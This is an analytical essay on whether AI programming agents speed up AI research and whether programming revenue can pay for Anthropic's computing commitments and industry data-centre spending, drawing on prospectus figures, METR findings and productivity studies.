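Software can check the results of some research tasks very reliably. If the task is to make training code run faster, for example, software can run the old and new versions, confirm that they give the same results and compare the times. Tasks like this most strongly support Catalini's description of AI research as "self-grading".

Judging a result is harder. An automatic scorer would have counted the Qwen model's gains from random rewards as a great success. Researchers had to try other model families and newer tests to discover that the gains were largely specific to Qwen.

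Some results also take a long time to get, because a training recipe that improves faster at first may level off lower. After 1,000 hours of processor time, recipe A might reach 45% and recipe B only 40%, but A then levels off at 52% and B at 61%. A model that compared them at 1,000 hours would pick the wrong one, and writing the code faster wouldn't shorten the training needed to show that B is better.

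Choosing which question to study is probably the hardest part of AI research to score. A team may have to work on a question for a year before anyone can tell whether it was worth the time, and nobody can know what the team would have found if it had worked on something else.

### If programming is 40% of the work

A 100-day research project might involve 40 days of programming, 30 of choosing questions and judging results, and 30 of waiting for experiments. If programming became ten times faster, those 40 days would shrink to 4 and the project would take 64 days, making it only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant programming would leave 60 days of other work, so by Amdahl's law the project could be at most 1.67 times as fast.

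| What AI speeds up | Days needed | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1.0 |
| Programming, tenfold | 64 | 1.6 |
| Programming tenfold, choosing and judging twofold | 49 | 2.0 |
| Programming, choosing and judging, all tenfold | 37 | 2.7 |
| The same, with waiting time halved | 22 | 4.5 |

The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same project in the same way, but they might not. When code takes less work to write, a team can test ten versions of an idea instead of one, and the best of the ten may be much better than the first. The benefit could then exceed 1.6, though testing ten versions also takes about ten times as much computing power.

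### What the companies measure

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its shared software in May 2026. According to Mint, the share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

This shows who wrote the code, but not how much faster the work went. A programmer who used to write 1,000 lines a week might now write 500 and have Claude write 2,000. Claude would then write 80% of her code, and the weekly total would be 2.5 times as large. Whether she gets 2.5 times as much done depends on what the extra lines are for and how long she spends reviewing them.

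In September, Anthropic published a measure closer to research, estimating that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make the ratings. If the work Claude leads took people no time and nothing else changed, people would have only the remaining 74% to do, and research and development would go about 1.35 times as fast overall. The real effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead.

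OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, models were improving on programming benchmarks without getting much better at the research that the programming is meant to support.

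A small study from July 2026 points to the same weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. The failures came in the part of research that has no automatic check. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, though, the original authors may have preferred their own approach, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

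### Has progress become faster?

The most direct test of whether better programming speeds up AI research is whether models are improving faster than they used to. As of September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Two months later, an outside group reached a different conclusion.

Anthropic gave METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, access to internal data from mid-August to late October. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the reason, and its researchers' best guess was that much of the acceleration came from the use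 of AI.

This is the strongest public evidence for the research loop, because METR saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models. But outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted much of the detail. METR's own team disagreed on some points, and METR warned that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would inflate the recent figure.

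METR also cautions that it measured the doubling on "well-specified tasks", which software or a language model can grade, and that the acceleration may not extend to messier ones. The research loop could therefore be speeding up progress in verifiable domains while doing much less for business plans and novels.

In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say by how much. He also noted METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though METR thinks the pace could increase further. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too.

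If programming had been only 40% of Anthropic's research, as in the example, faster programming alone could not have doubled the pace. For the pace to have doubled, either programming made up more of the work, Claude also helped with other parts, or faster programming changed what researchers chose to try.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. In an April 2026 note on the policy, Anthropic described the threshold in terms of AI doubling the rate of progress. A doubled rate does not meet that description if part of the increase has other causes. For example, if the rate would have risen by 30% without AI, then AI made progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2/1.3).

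According to *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, an article on the Romanian news site Ziare, Anthropic warned in its amended share prospectus of 2 November that it could soon reach the threshold, judging by internal evaluations and projections for future models. None of its existing models had reached it. The company added that it had previously failed to foresee significant accelerations and might fail again.

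Eight days later, Anthropic went further. In its amendment of 10 November, it said it had determined that it met the threshold, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. This determination is partly a forecast, because Anthropic based it on the progress it expected and on its overall acceleration, not on abilities it had observed in current models.

Companies have mixed motives when they write such passages. A prospectus has to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, so a company has reason to mention risks early. But a warning that the product may soon transform its own development can also make the shares more attractive. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October version as putting "closing the loop" at the centre of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

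In recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design, build and train their successors without people directing each step. In a June essay reported by Fortune (2026), Anthropic said this had not happened yet but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It also told investors that it did not expect to be able to let Claude develop new frontier models safely without substantial human oversight. That oversight would limit how much AI could speed up research. If it took up 5% of the original work and people could do it no faster, research could never go more than 20 times as fast.

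### When would the loop sustain itself?

AI research can speed up without continuing to accelerate. New ideas usually become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so better AI researchers may only offset the rising difficulty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the condition for progress to keep accelerating. The analysis starts when AI can do all AI research, which no current system can, and assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed from then on.

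An AI system that does research could keep doubling the efficiency of its own software, with each doubling taking longer than the last. Suppose the system writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months.

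If the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, and the third takes four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. New ideas are still getting harder to find, but the number of researchers is growing faster than the difficulty. If this continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, which is impossible, so physical limits would have to slow it down at some point.

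Progress therefore speeds up if each doubling of the software takes less than twice as much work as the one before. Forethought expresses this with a number *r*, the number of times the software doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers are available to do it, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the later ones go as follows:

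| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 480 days |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 98 days |
| 1 | the same | 30 days |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 14 days |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 7.5 days |

Even a slowing loop could matter a great deal. With *r* at 0.7, the first five doublings would take about ten months and make the software 32 times as good. Forethought thinks that may be roughly comparable to the yearly improvement in the best systems today, including gains from better chips and bigger budgets.

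Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. These estimates use rough stand-ins for effort, such as the number of researchers in a field. The image-recognition figure also measures how efficiently systems can be trained, but the number of AI systems that can do research on a given set of chips depends on how efficiently they run once trained.

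Forethought raised its estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements that such figures miss, including entirely new abilities. It then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because the chips are assumed to be fixed. Both adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other. In the model, this quantity determines whether the loop would speed up or slow down, but nobody has measured it well enough to predict which would happen.

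It also has little bearing on the present, because people still choose the questions and judge the results. While they do, doubling the number of AI systems doing research won't double the amount of research done. Anthropic's acceleration is consistent with both a one-time gain from automating part of the work and the first stage of a feedback loop in which AI keeps speeding up AI research. If the pace doubled again, in less time than the first doubling took, that would be much better evidence for the loop.

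### Would research run out of computing power?

The main objection to a self-sustaining loop is that ideas have to be tested on chips. A company with enough chips for 100 experiments a month can't run 1,000 just because it has ten times as many ideas. The past estimates of *r* may also be too high, because computing power was growing throughout the period they cover. Each new scale of computing let researchers find methods that nobody could try before, and those easy discoveries would run out if the stock of chips were fixed.

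One of Forethought's replies is that better researchers would waste fewer experiments. If careful selection raises the number of experiments that produce an improvement from 5 in 100 to 10, the company makes twice as many discoveries with the same chips. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts and stop a failing run early. This would help a great deal at first, but even if all 100 experiments succeeded, the company would make only 20 times as many discoveries as it did with 5 successes.

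More efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a company needs half as much per experiment, it can run twice as many with the same computing. This answers the objection well for experiments of a fixed size, but less well if the company uses the efficiency gains to build larger models, because a full-scale test then needs as much computing as before.

Researchers can also test an idea on a small model and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Not every result extrapolates that far, and a short test would miss recipe B's higher ceiling, for instance. Small tests are probably more reliable for pre-training than for newer methods, because companies have years of experience with how pre-training scores change with scale.

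Finally, some improvements need little training. Researchers can write better prompts or better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in stages. Nobody knows how far these methods can go without better models. Forethought puts *r* towards the lower end of its range if progress requires large experiments.

METR's findings give the replies some support, because Anthropic's progress sped up for reasons other than growth in training compute. But Anthropic's stock of chips wasn't fixed, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

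Training time is a separate limit, because pre-training a frontier model can occupy a large data centre for several months, and adding researchers doesn't by itself make it finish sooner. Forethought replies that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to train faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain to use on a larger model. On this view, training time would delay an acceleration but not prevent it. This assumes that efficiency improves fast enough to shorten each run, which is less certain if models have to keep growing to improve.

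A company that runs short of computing power would first try to buy more, so the research loop depends on the funding loop.

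## How much of the spending on AI does programming pay for?

Outsiders can examine the funding loop more closely than the other two because Anthropic has published its financial results. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, and it added newer figures in November. The prospectus reports booked revenue, what the company earned in a given period. Most earlier figures for AI companies were run rates, which take recent revenue, usually one month's, and scale it up to a year. For a fast-growing company, the run rate at the end of a year is far higher than the booked revenue for that year. The $9 billion to $10 billion that Amodei gave for the end of 2025 fits a run rate, while Anthropic's booked revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion.

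### What Anthropic earns

Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times the amount for the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. The operating results below are what remains after the costs of running the business, including training new models. The results for the first two quarters come from the Hindustan Times article *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*.

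| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | profit of just under $1 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was more than $8 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

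Anthropic's second-quarter profit was partly due to timing. The company buys most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand jumped in the spring, revenue rose much faster than computing costs. In the third quarter it had to buy about $5 billion of extra capacity at short notice and higher prices, and revenue per dollar spent on computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72. The third-quarter loss also includes about $2 billion for matching charitable donations, without which Anthropic would have made a profit of roughly $1.4 billion.

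About $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year comes from convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the investor can swap for shares, and the loss recorded on it grows as investors value the company more highly. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can swap the loan for 1% of its shares. If the company's value then rises from $100 billion to $900 billion, the note is worth $9 billion to the investor. Accounting rules treat the note as a debt, so the company records the $8 billion increase as a loss, even though it hasn't paid out any money.

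*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) calls the charge "one-time", but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* lists a similar charge in every year since 2023, including $34.3 billion in 2025. The operating loss for the half-year was only $693 million, and about $7.7 billion more of the net loss came from other items outside ordinary operations. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, though part of that came from the timing of payments.

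The funding loop depends on how much Anthropic has left for training after serving its customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that running Claude for paying customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half, out of $16.3 billion in revenue. After marketing and the fees that partners take for selling Claude, $10.8 billion remained, or about 66 cents of every dollar of revenue. At least $5.9 billion of computing then went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, though this figure is an estimate because Anthropic doesn't publish the split.

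Since the company ended the half-year only $693 million short, its customers paid for nearly all of that research. This is good evidence for the weak claim at early 2026 levels of spending, but Anthropic has agreed to buy far more computing in the coming years.

### How much of that comes from programming?

Sacra's account of the filing divides revenue by how customers pay and gives no share for programming. Usage charges brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months, and subscriptions brought in 21%. These figures don't show programming's share, because a law firm may pay by usage and a programmer may use Claude Code on a subscription.

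The most specific outside figure, now old, comes from an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, who put Claude Code's run rate above $2.5 billion in February 2026. Estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported by 许 in *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*, imply that Anthropic's total run rate was about $12 billion at the end of January. Claude Code alone was therefore about a fifth of the total. Programming as a whole brings in more, because other companies also pay Anthropic to use Claude in their programming tools.

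Programming probably became more important as the year went on. The Morningstar analyst calls Claude Code the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) also credits it with the surge early in the year, and says Anthropic and its rivals are still looking for a way into a much bigger market beyond programming. Neither estimates programming's share.

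Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that estimates the market every year, has a more recent figure. It estimates that businesses spent $34.0 billion on AI programming in 2026, 7.7 times as much as the previous year (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, together took $24.0 billion of that. Menlo discloses in its report that it owns a stake in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the market looking large.

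Menlo surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers and combined their answers with its own model of the market. The respondents oversee a little over $4 billion of AI spending, so even if they spent all of it on programming, most of the $34 billion would have to come from the model. Menlo's breakdown also leaves nothing for the programming tools that Microsoft and Google sell. It assigns $10.1 billion to independent companies such as Cursor and Cognition, and Claude Code and Codex account for the rest of the market. Either the categories overlap or Menlo has counted the Microsoft and Google tools elsewhere.

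The growth rate is more believable. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* gives Menlo's estimate for 2025 as $4 billion. Anthropic's booked revenue has grown faster than the market Menlo estimated.

A rough but reasonable estimate is that programming brings in a third to a half of Anthropic's 2026 revenue. If Anthropic's fourth quarter only matches its third, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion. If Claude Code took two thirds of the $24 billion, it would bring in $16 billion, about a third of the year's total. Adding what Cursor and similar companies pay for Claude could bring programming's share closer to half. The two thirds is an assumption, and the rest of the estimate depends on the accuracy of Menlo's model.

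### OpenAI

OpenAI has not filed a public prospectus, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The accounts show revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, so OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

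Very little of that revenue came from programming agents. Menlo estimates that Claude Code and Codex together brought in about $1 billion in 2025, so business customers' use of Codex can't have accounted for more than about 8% of OpenAI's revenue. For 2026 there are only unaudited figures and outside estimates. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 65% of OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter still came from subscriptions, many of them consumers' ChatGPT subscriptions. Since then, Hindustan Times reports, daily use of Codex rose tenfold between early August and late October, but revenue may not have risen as much, particularly when companies are cutting prices to win customers from each other.

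So programming has paid for much more of Anthropic's growth than of OpenAI's, which makes Anthropic's accounts a poor guide to the whole industry.

### Programming revenue and data centres

Most of the money for data centres comes from much larger companies. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* reports that, in May 2026, the largest cloud companies planned close to $690 billion of capital expenditure for the year. After the first-quarter results of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the Financial Times put those four companies' plans at about $725 billion, compared with $410 billion in 2025.

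It would be unfair to compare $725 billion directly with one year's sales, because the equipment lasts for several years. Accountants spread the cost over its useful life, and the yearly amount is called depreciation. Over five years, $725 billion comes to $145 billion a year, and $34 billion of programming revenue is 23% of that. Other reasonable choices give different answers:

| What programming revenue has to cover | Yearly cost | $34 billion as a share |
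|---|---|---|
| 2026 spending, over five years | $145 billion | 23% |
| 2026 spending, over three years | $242 billion | 14% |
| 2025 and 2026 spending, over five years | $227 billion | 15% |
| 2026 spending, all at once | $725 billion | 5% |

The third row matters most if spending stays high, because each year's purchases add to the depreciation from earlier purchases. If the four companies kept spending $725 billion a year, the yearly cost would reach $725 billion in the fifth year, and programming revenue would have to be more than 20 times its present size to cover it.

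The 23% is also too high for other reasons. Customers pay the $34 billion to companies such as Anthropic and Cursor, which pass on only part of it to the owners of data centres. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure. If that were typical, about $20 billion of the $34 billion would reach the owners, or 14% of $145 billion, and they would still have to pay for electricity, staff and interest out of it. Some of the $34 billion also comes from the owners themselves rather than from outside the industry. Meta and Microsoft have spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology, much of it for their own programmers.

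On the other hand, the sum assumes that all capital expenditure is for AI and that all of that AI is for programming. Alphabet and Amazon also build data centres for ordinary cloud computing and their own websites. Meta uses AI to choose which advertisements people see, and any extra sales count as advertising revenue. Menlo's figure comes from a survey of American businesses and leaves out what individuals spend. Even in Menlo's figures, programming is less than half of the $77.3 billion that businesses spent on AI applications, and chatbots account for another $25.0 billion.

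How much AI earns in total depends on what is counted. Dubach compares four figures that journalists have all called "the AI market". The smallest was Menlo's $37 billion for American business spending on generative AI in 2025, and the largest was Gartner's forecast of almost $1.5 trillion for all AI spending worldwide that year. If Gartner's total includes spending on the data centres themselves, it can't be used for this comparison, because the same money would count as both earnings and spending. The run rates that AI companies have disclosed total $100 billion to $135 billion worldwide. Dubach's own cautious minimum for judging whether the data centres can pay for themselves is $63 billion to $73 billion.

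Based on the sum of run rates, AI revenue was well above the $82 billion a year of depreciation from 2025's spending, but well below the $227 billion a year from 2025 and 2026 together. Depreciation on a data centre starts only when it goes into service, so revenue can look healthy against depreciation in one quarter and poor a year later without any fall in sales. The gap between revenue and actual spending is a better guide to how much outside money the industry needs. The four large companies can get most of that money from their older businesses, but Anthropic has no older business to draw on.

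### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Before Anthropic published a total, estimates of its computing commitments differed by hundreds of billions of dollars. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that a confidential version of the prospectus listed commitments of at least $518 billion over a decade. The public version in October left the total blank, so newspapers added up the contracts it described. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that the best-known result, $807 billion, includes both firm commitments and spending that might never happen.

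The first of the November amendments replaced these estimates with about $895 billion. The second, on 10 November, raised the figure to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would need more than 13 years of revenue to cover its $900.9 billion in contracts. Some of those contracts run until 2045, so the $70.7 billion due in the next year is a better test of whether it can pay. In the third quarter, computing and infrastructure took 58% of revenue, and the company came close to breaking even. The table shows what share of revenue the $70.7 billion would take at different rates of growth.

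| Revenue growth each quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $68 billion | 104% |
| 12.5% | $92 billion | 77% |
| 25% | $122 billion | 58% |
| 47%, as in the third quarter | $195 billion | 36% |

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 25% every quarter, or about 2.4-fold over the year, to keep computing costs at their present share of revenue. The required growth is probably higher, because the company may again need to buy capacity at short notice beyond what it has already ordered.

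Recent growth is close to that rate, but the evidence conflicts. The Irish Times cites a calculation by the former stock analyst Henry Blodget that monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. Growth of 4% a month is about 12.5% a quarter. Sacra estimates that the run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, or 23% in about three months. The slow growth in September may have been partly seasonal, as Anthropic suggests, or an early sign that the customers most eager for Claude Code already have it.

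The requirement keeps rising after that. About $447 billion of the total is due before 2031, and payments after the first year average roughly $116 billion a year. If those payments took 58% of revenue, annual sales would have to reach $200 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* also concludes that annual revenue has to reach the hundreds of billions, and warns that the company could struggle if demand for Claude Code and its other products is nearly saturated.

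Programming is unlikely to cover the computing bill by itself. At a third to a half of revenue, it would bring in $41 billion to $61 billion in the 25% case, less than the $70.7 billion due. Programming revenue would have to grow faster than the rest of the business, or Claude would have to sell equally well for office work, where software can check much less of the result. Relying on office work would make the weak claim depend on some of the transfer that the strong claim needs.

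Anthropic can escape some of the commitments. Tom's Hardware lists a contract worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the computers, and it can't cancel $161.2 billion of chip leases with Broadcom unless there is a default. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough for almost two years of payments at the $70.7 billion rate, and its share listing in November raised a good deal more. A year of slow sales would therefore hurt Anthropic but not bankrupt it. Several such years could, and whether they happen will depend on how much customers gain from programming agents.

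### What mathematics contributes

Mathematics brings in almost no money directly. Sacra says Anthropic has not separately disclosed any commercially significant revenue from scientific research. Pure mathematics has fewer paying customers than biology or chemistry, where drug companies fund research.

It also costs very little. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate a cost of up to $1,000 per problem. At that rate, all the problems that OpenAI's model attempted for the October release would have cost about $4 million, excluding the cost of training the model. Anthropic earned that much in about half an hour in the third quarter.

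Mathematics helps fund AI mainly by providing easily checked training material for models that companies then sell for other work, such as programming. But mathematics may not be essential even for this, because in Yin and colleagues' experiment, training a small model on conversation improved its programming almost as much as training it on mathematics.

Proving famous theorems is also good publicity. Investors can appreciate a proof of an old conjecture more easily than a better score on a programming benchmark, and it may persuade some of them that the next model could do much more than write code. Nobody has measured how much investment this attracts. Any such effect depends on investors taking success in mathematics as a sign of general ability, and they would have less reason to invest if that turned out to be wrong.

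## Do customers gain enough from AI programming to keep paying?

Customers are paying for AI programming now, but revenue alone doesn't show whether they gain enough from it to continue. Many companies are still trying the tools out, and some require their staff to use them, so part of this year's spending may be based more on hope than on results. Code can also pass every test and still be worthless, as when a model adds a feature to a web shop that works exactly as specified but that no shopper ever uses.

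Early experiments had conflicting results. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, three companies gave a random selection of their developers an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Among the 4,867 developers, those using the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI than without it. Both studies used tools much weaker than today's agents.

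### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer each month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds it to the company's software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

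By the end of the study, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. They then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Only about 12% came when a developer first used the tools, and the rest built up with use.

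The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive developers may use it more. Two other statistical methods put the average effect at only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows over time.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than the total, though some of the extra fixes may have repaired faults in AI-written code. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes stayed about the same. Neither figure measures whether code that works now will be hard to maintain.

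The company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure is about $19 per pull request, more than ten times as much as in July. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month (an invented figure), $856 adds less than 6% to that cost, so even a 12% gain in output would justify it, provided the extra code is as valuable as the rest. If another year of growth raised the monthly bill ninefold, to about $7,700, the developer would have to produce at least 50% more to justify it.

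This company was also an unusually favourable case, because it set no limits on use of the tools and many of its projects were new. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in projects created since 2022. In older projects the estimated increase was only 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. METR's developers worked on mature projects, which may partly explain why AI slowed them down. A bank that depends on decades-old software may gain less than a start-up from the same tools.

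### From written code to used software

A company benefits when its software improves, which happens several steps after a model writes the code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures these steps separately for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work independently.

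| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks further once the software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new applications rose in most of them, but total use of new applications in the first three months after release did not rise in any. A growing share had almost no users. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

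Much of the loss between code and release comes from work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a product is ready. If that work takes as long as before, more code mostly creates a longer queue. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If *X* is the amount of code and *H* the amount of human effort, both set to 1 at the start and given equal weight for simplicity, then

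output = (½*X*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If this output then goes through a second stage of the same kind, such as preparing a release, the 26% gain shrinks to 10%. Doubling both the code and the human effort at each stage would double the final output. So once code is plentiful, a tool that speeds up review is worth more than one that writes code even faster.

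At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Even so, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging than comparable ones without the label.

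Open-source projects also seem to be reviewing less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without explicit review. Skipping human review speeds up the work, but it might let through faults that the tests miss. How much customers eventually gain depends on whether AI reviewers catch those faults, and a low rate of reversed changes over a few months is only weak evidence that they do.

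The GitHub results probably understate what paying customers gain. They leave out most software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses, such as an insurer's claims system, which has no app-store downloads. A release can also contain more improvements than it used to. The figures are stronger evidence that counting lines of code exaggerates the benefit than that the benefit is only 30%.

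### Profits and spending limits

Effects on profit are harder to find. In May and June, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at companies and other organisations for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Eighty percent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's profit before interest and tax, about the same share as in 2025. Six percent both attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant.

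Gains could have grown even though the figure stayed at 37%, because a company whose AI gains rose from 1% of profit to 4% would give the same answer in both years. The question also covered every kind of AI, and only about a fifth of the organisations were using programming agents on a large scale. The answers are estimates by staff, who may not know how much of a change in profit came from AI.

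A company can also have good reason to keep paying for AI tools even if its profit doesn't rise. If every web shop uses AI to cut its programming costs, competition may force them all to pass the savings on to shoppers. A shop that then cancelled its tools would have higher costs than its rivals. The shops would therefore keep paying for AI, but they would have little extra profit with which to pay more.

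Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build its own with programming agents. These more direct savings are better evidence of value than a count of pull requests, although they come partly at the expense of other software companies, and the organisations now have to maintain what they built.

About one in five respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, while 60% expected their organisation to invest more in AI in the coming year. Customers who limit their spending aren't necessarily disappointed. Among the 92 respondents who reported the largest gains from AI, 18% said costs had limited their use of programming agents, compared with 6% of the others, probably because the heaviest users reach their budgets first.

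Other signs are less favourable. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that the consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has little reason to exaggerate a complaint about his own product, called companies' concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

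### What 900% revenue retention means

Anthropic's customers have nevertheless increased their spending very quickly. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months in September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers who were already paying a year earlier, including those who have since left, now pay about nine times as much in total.

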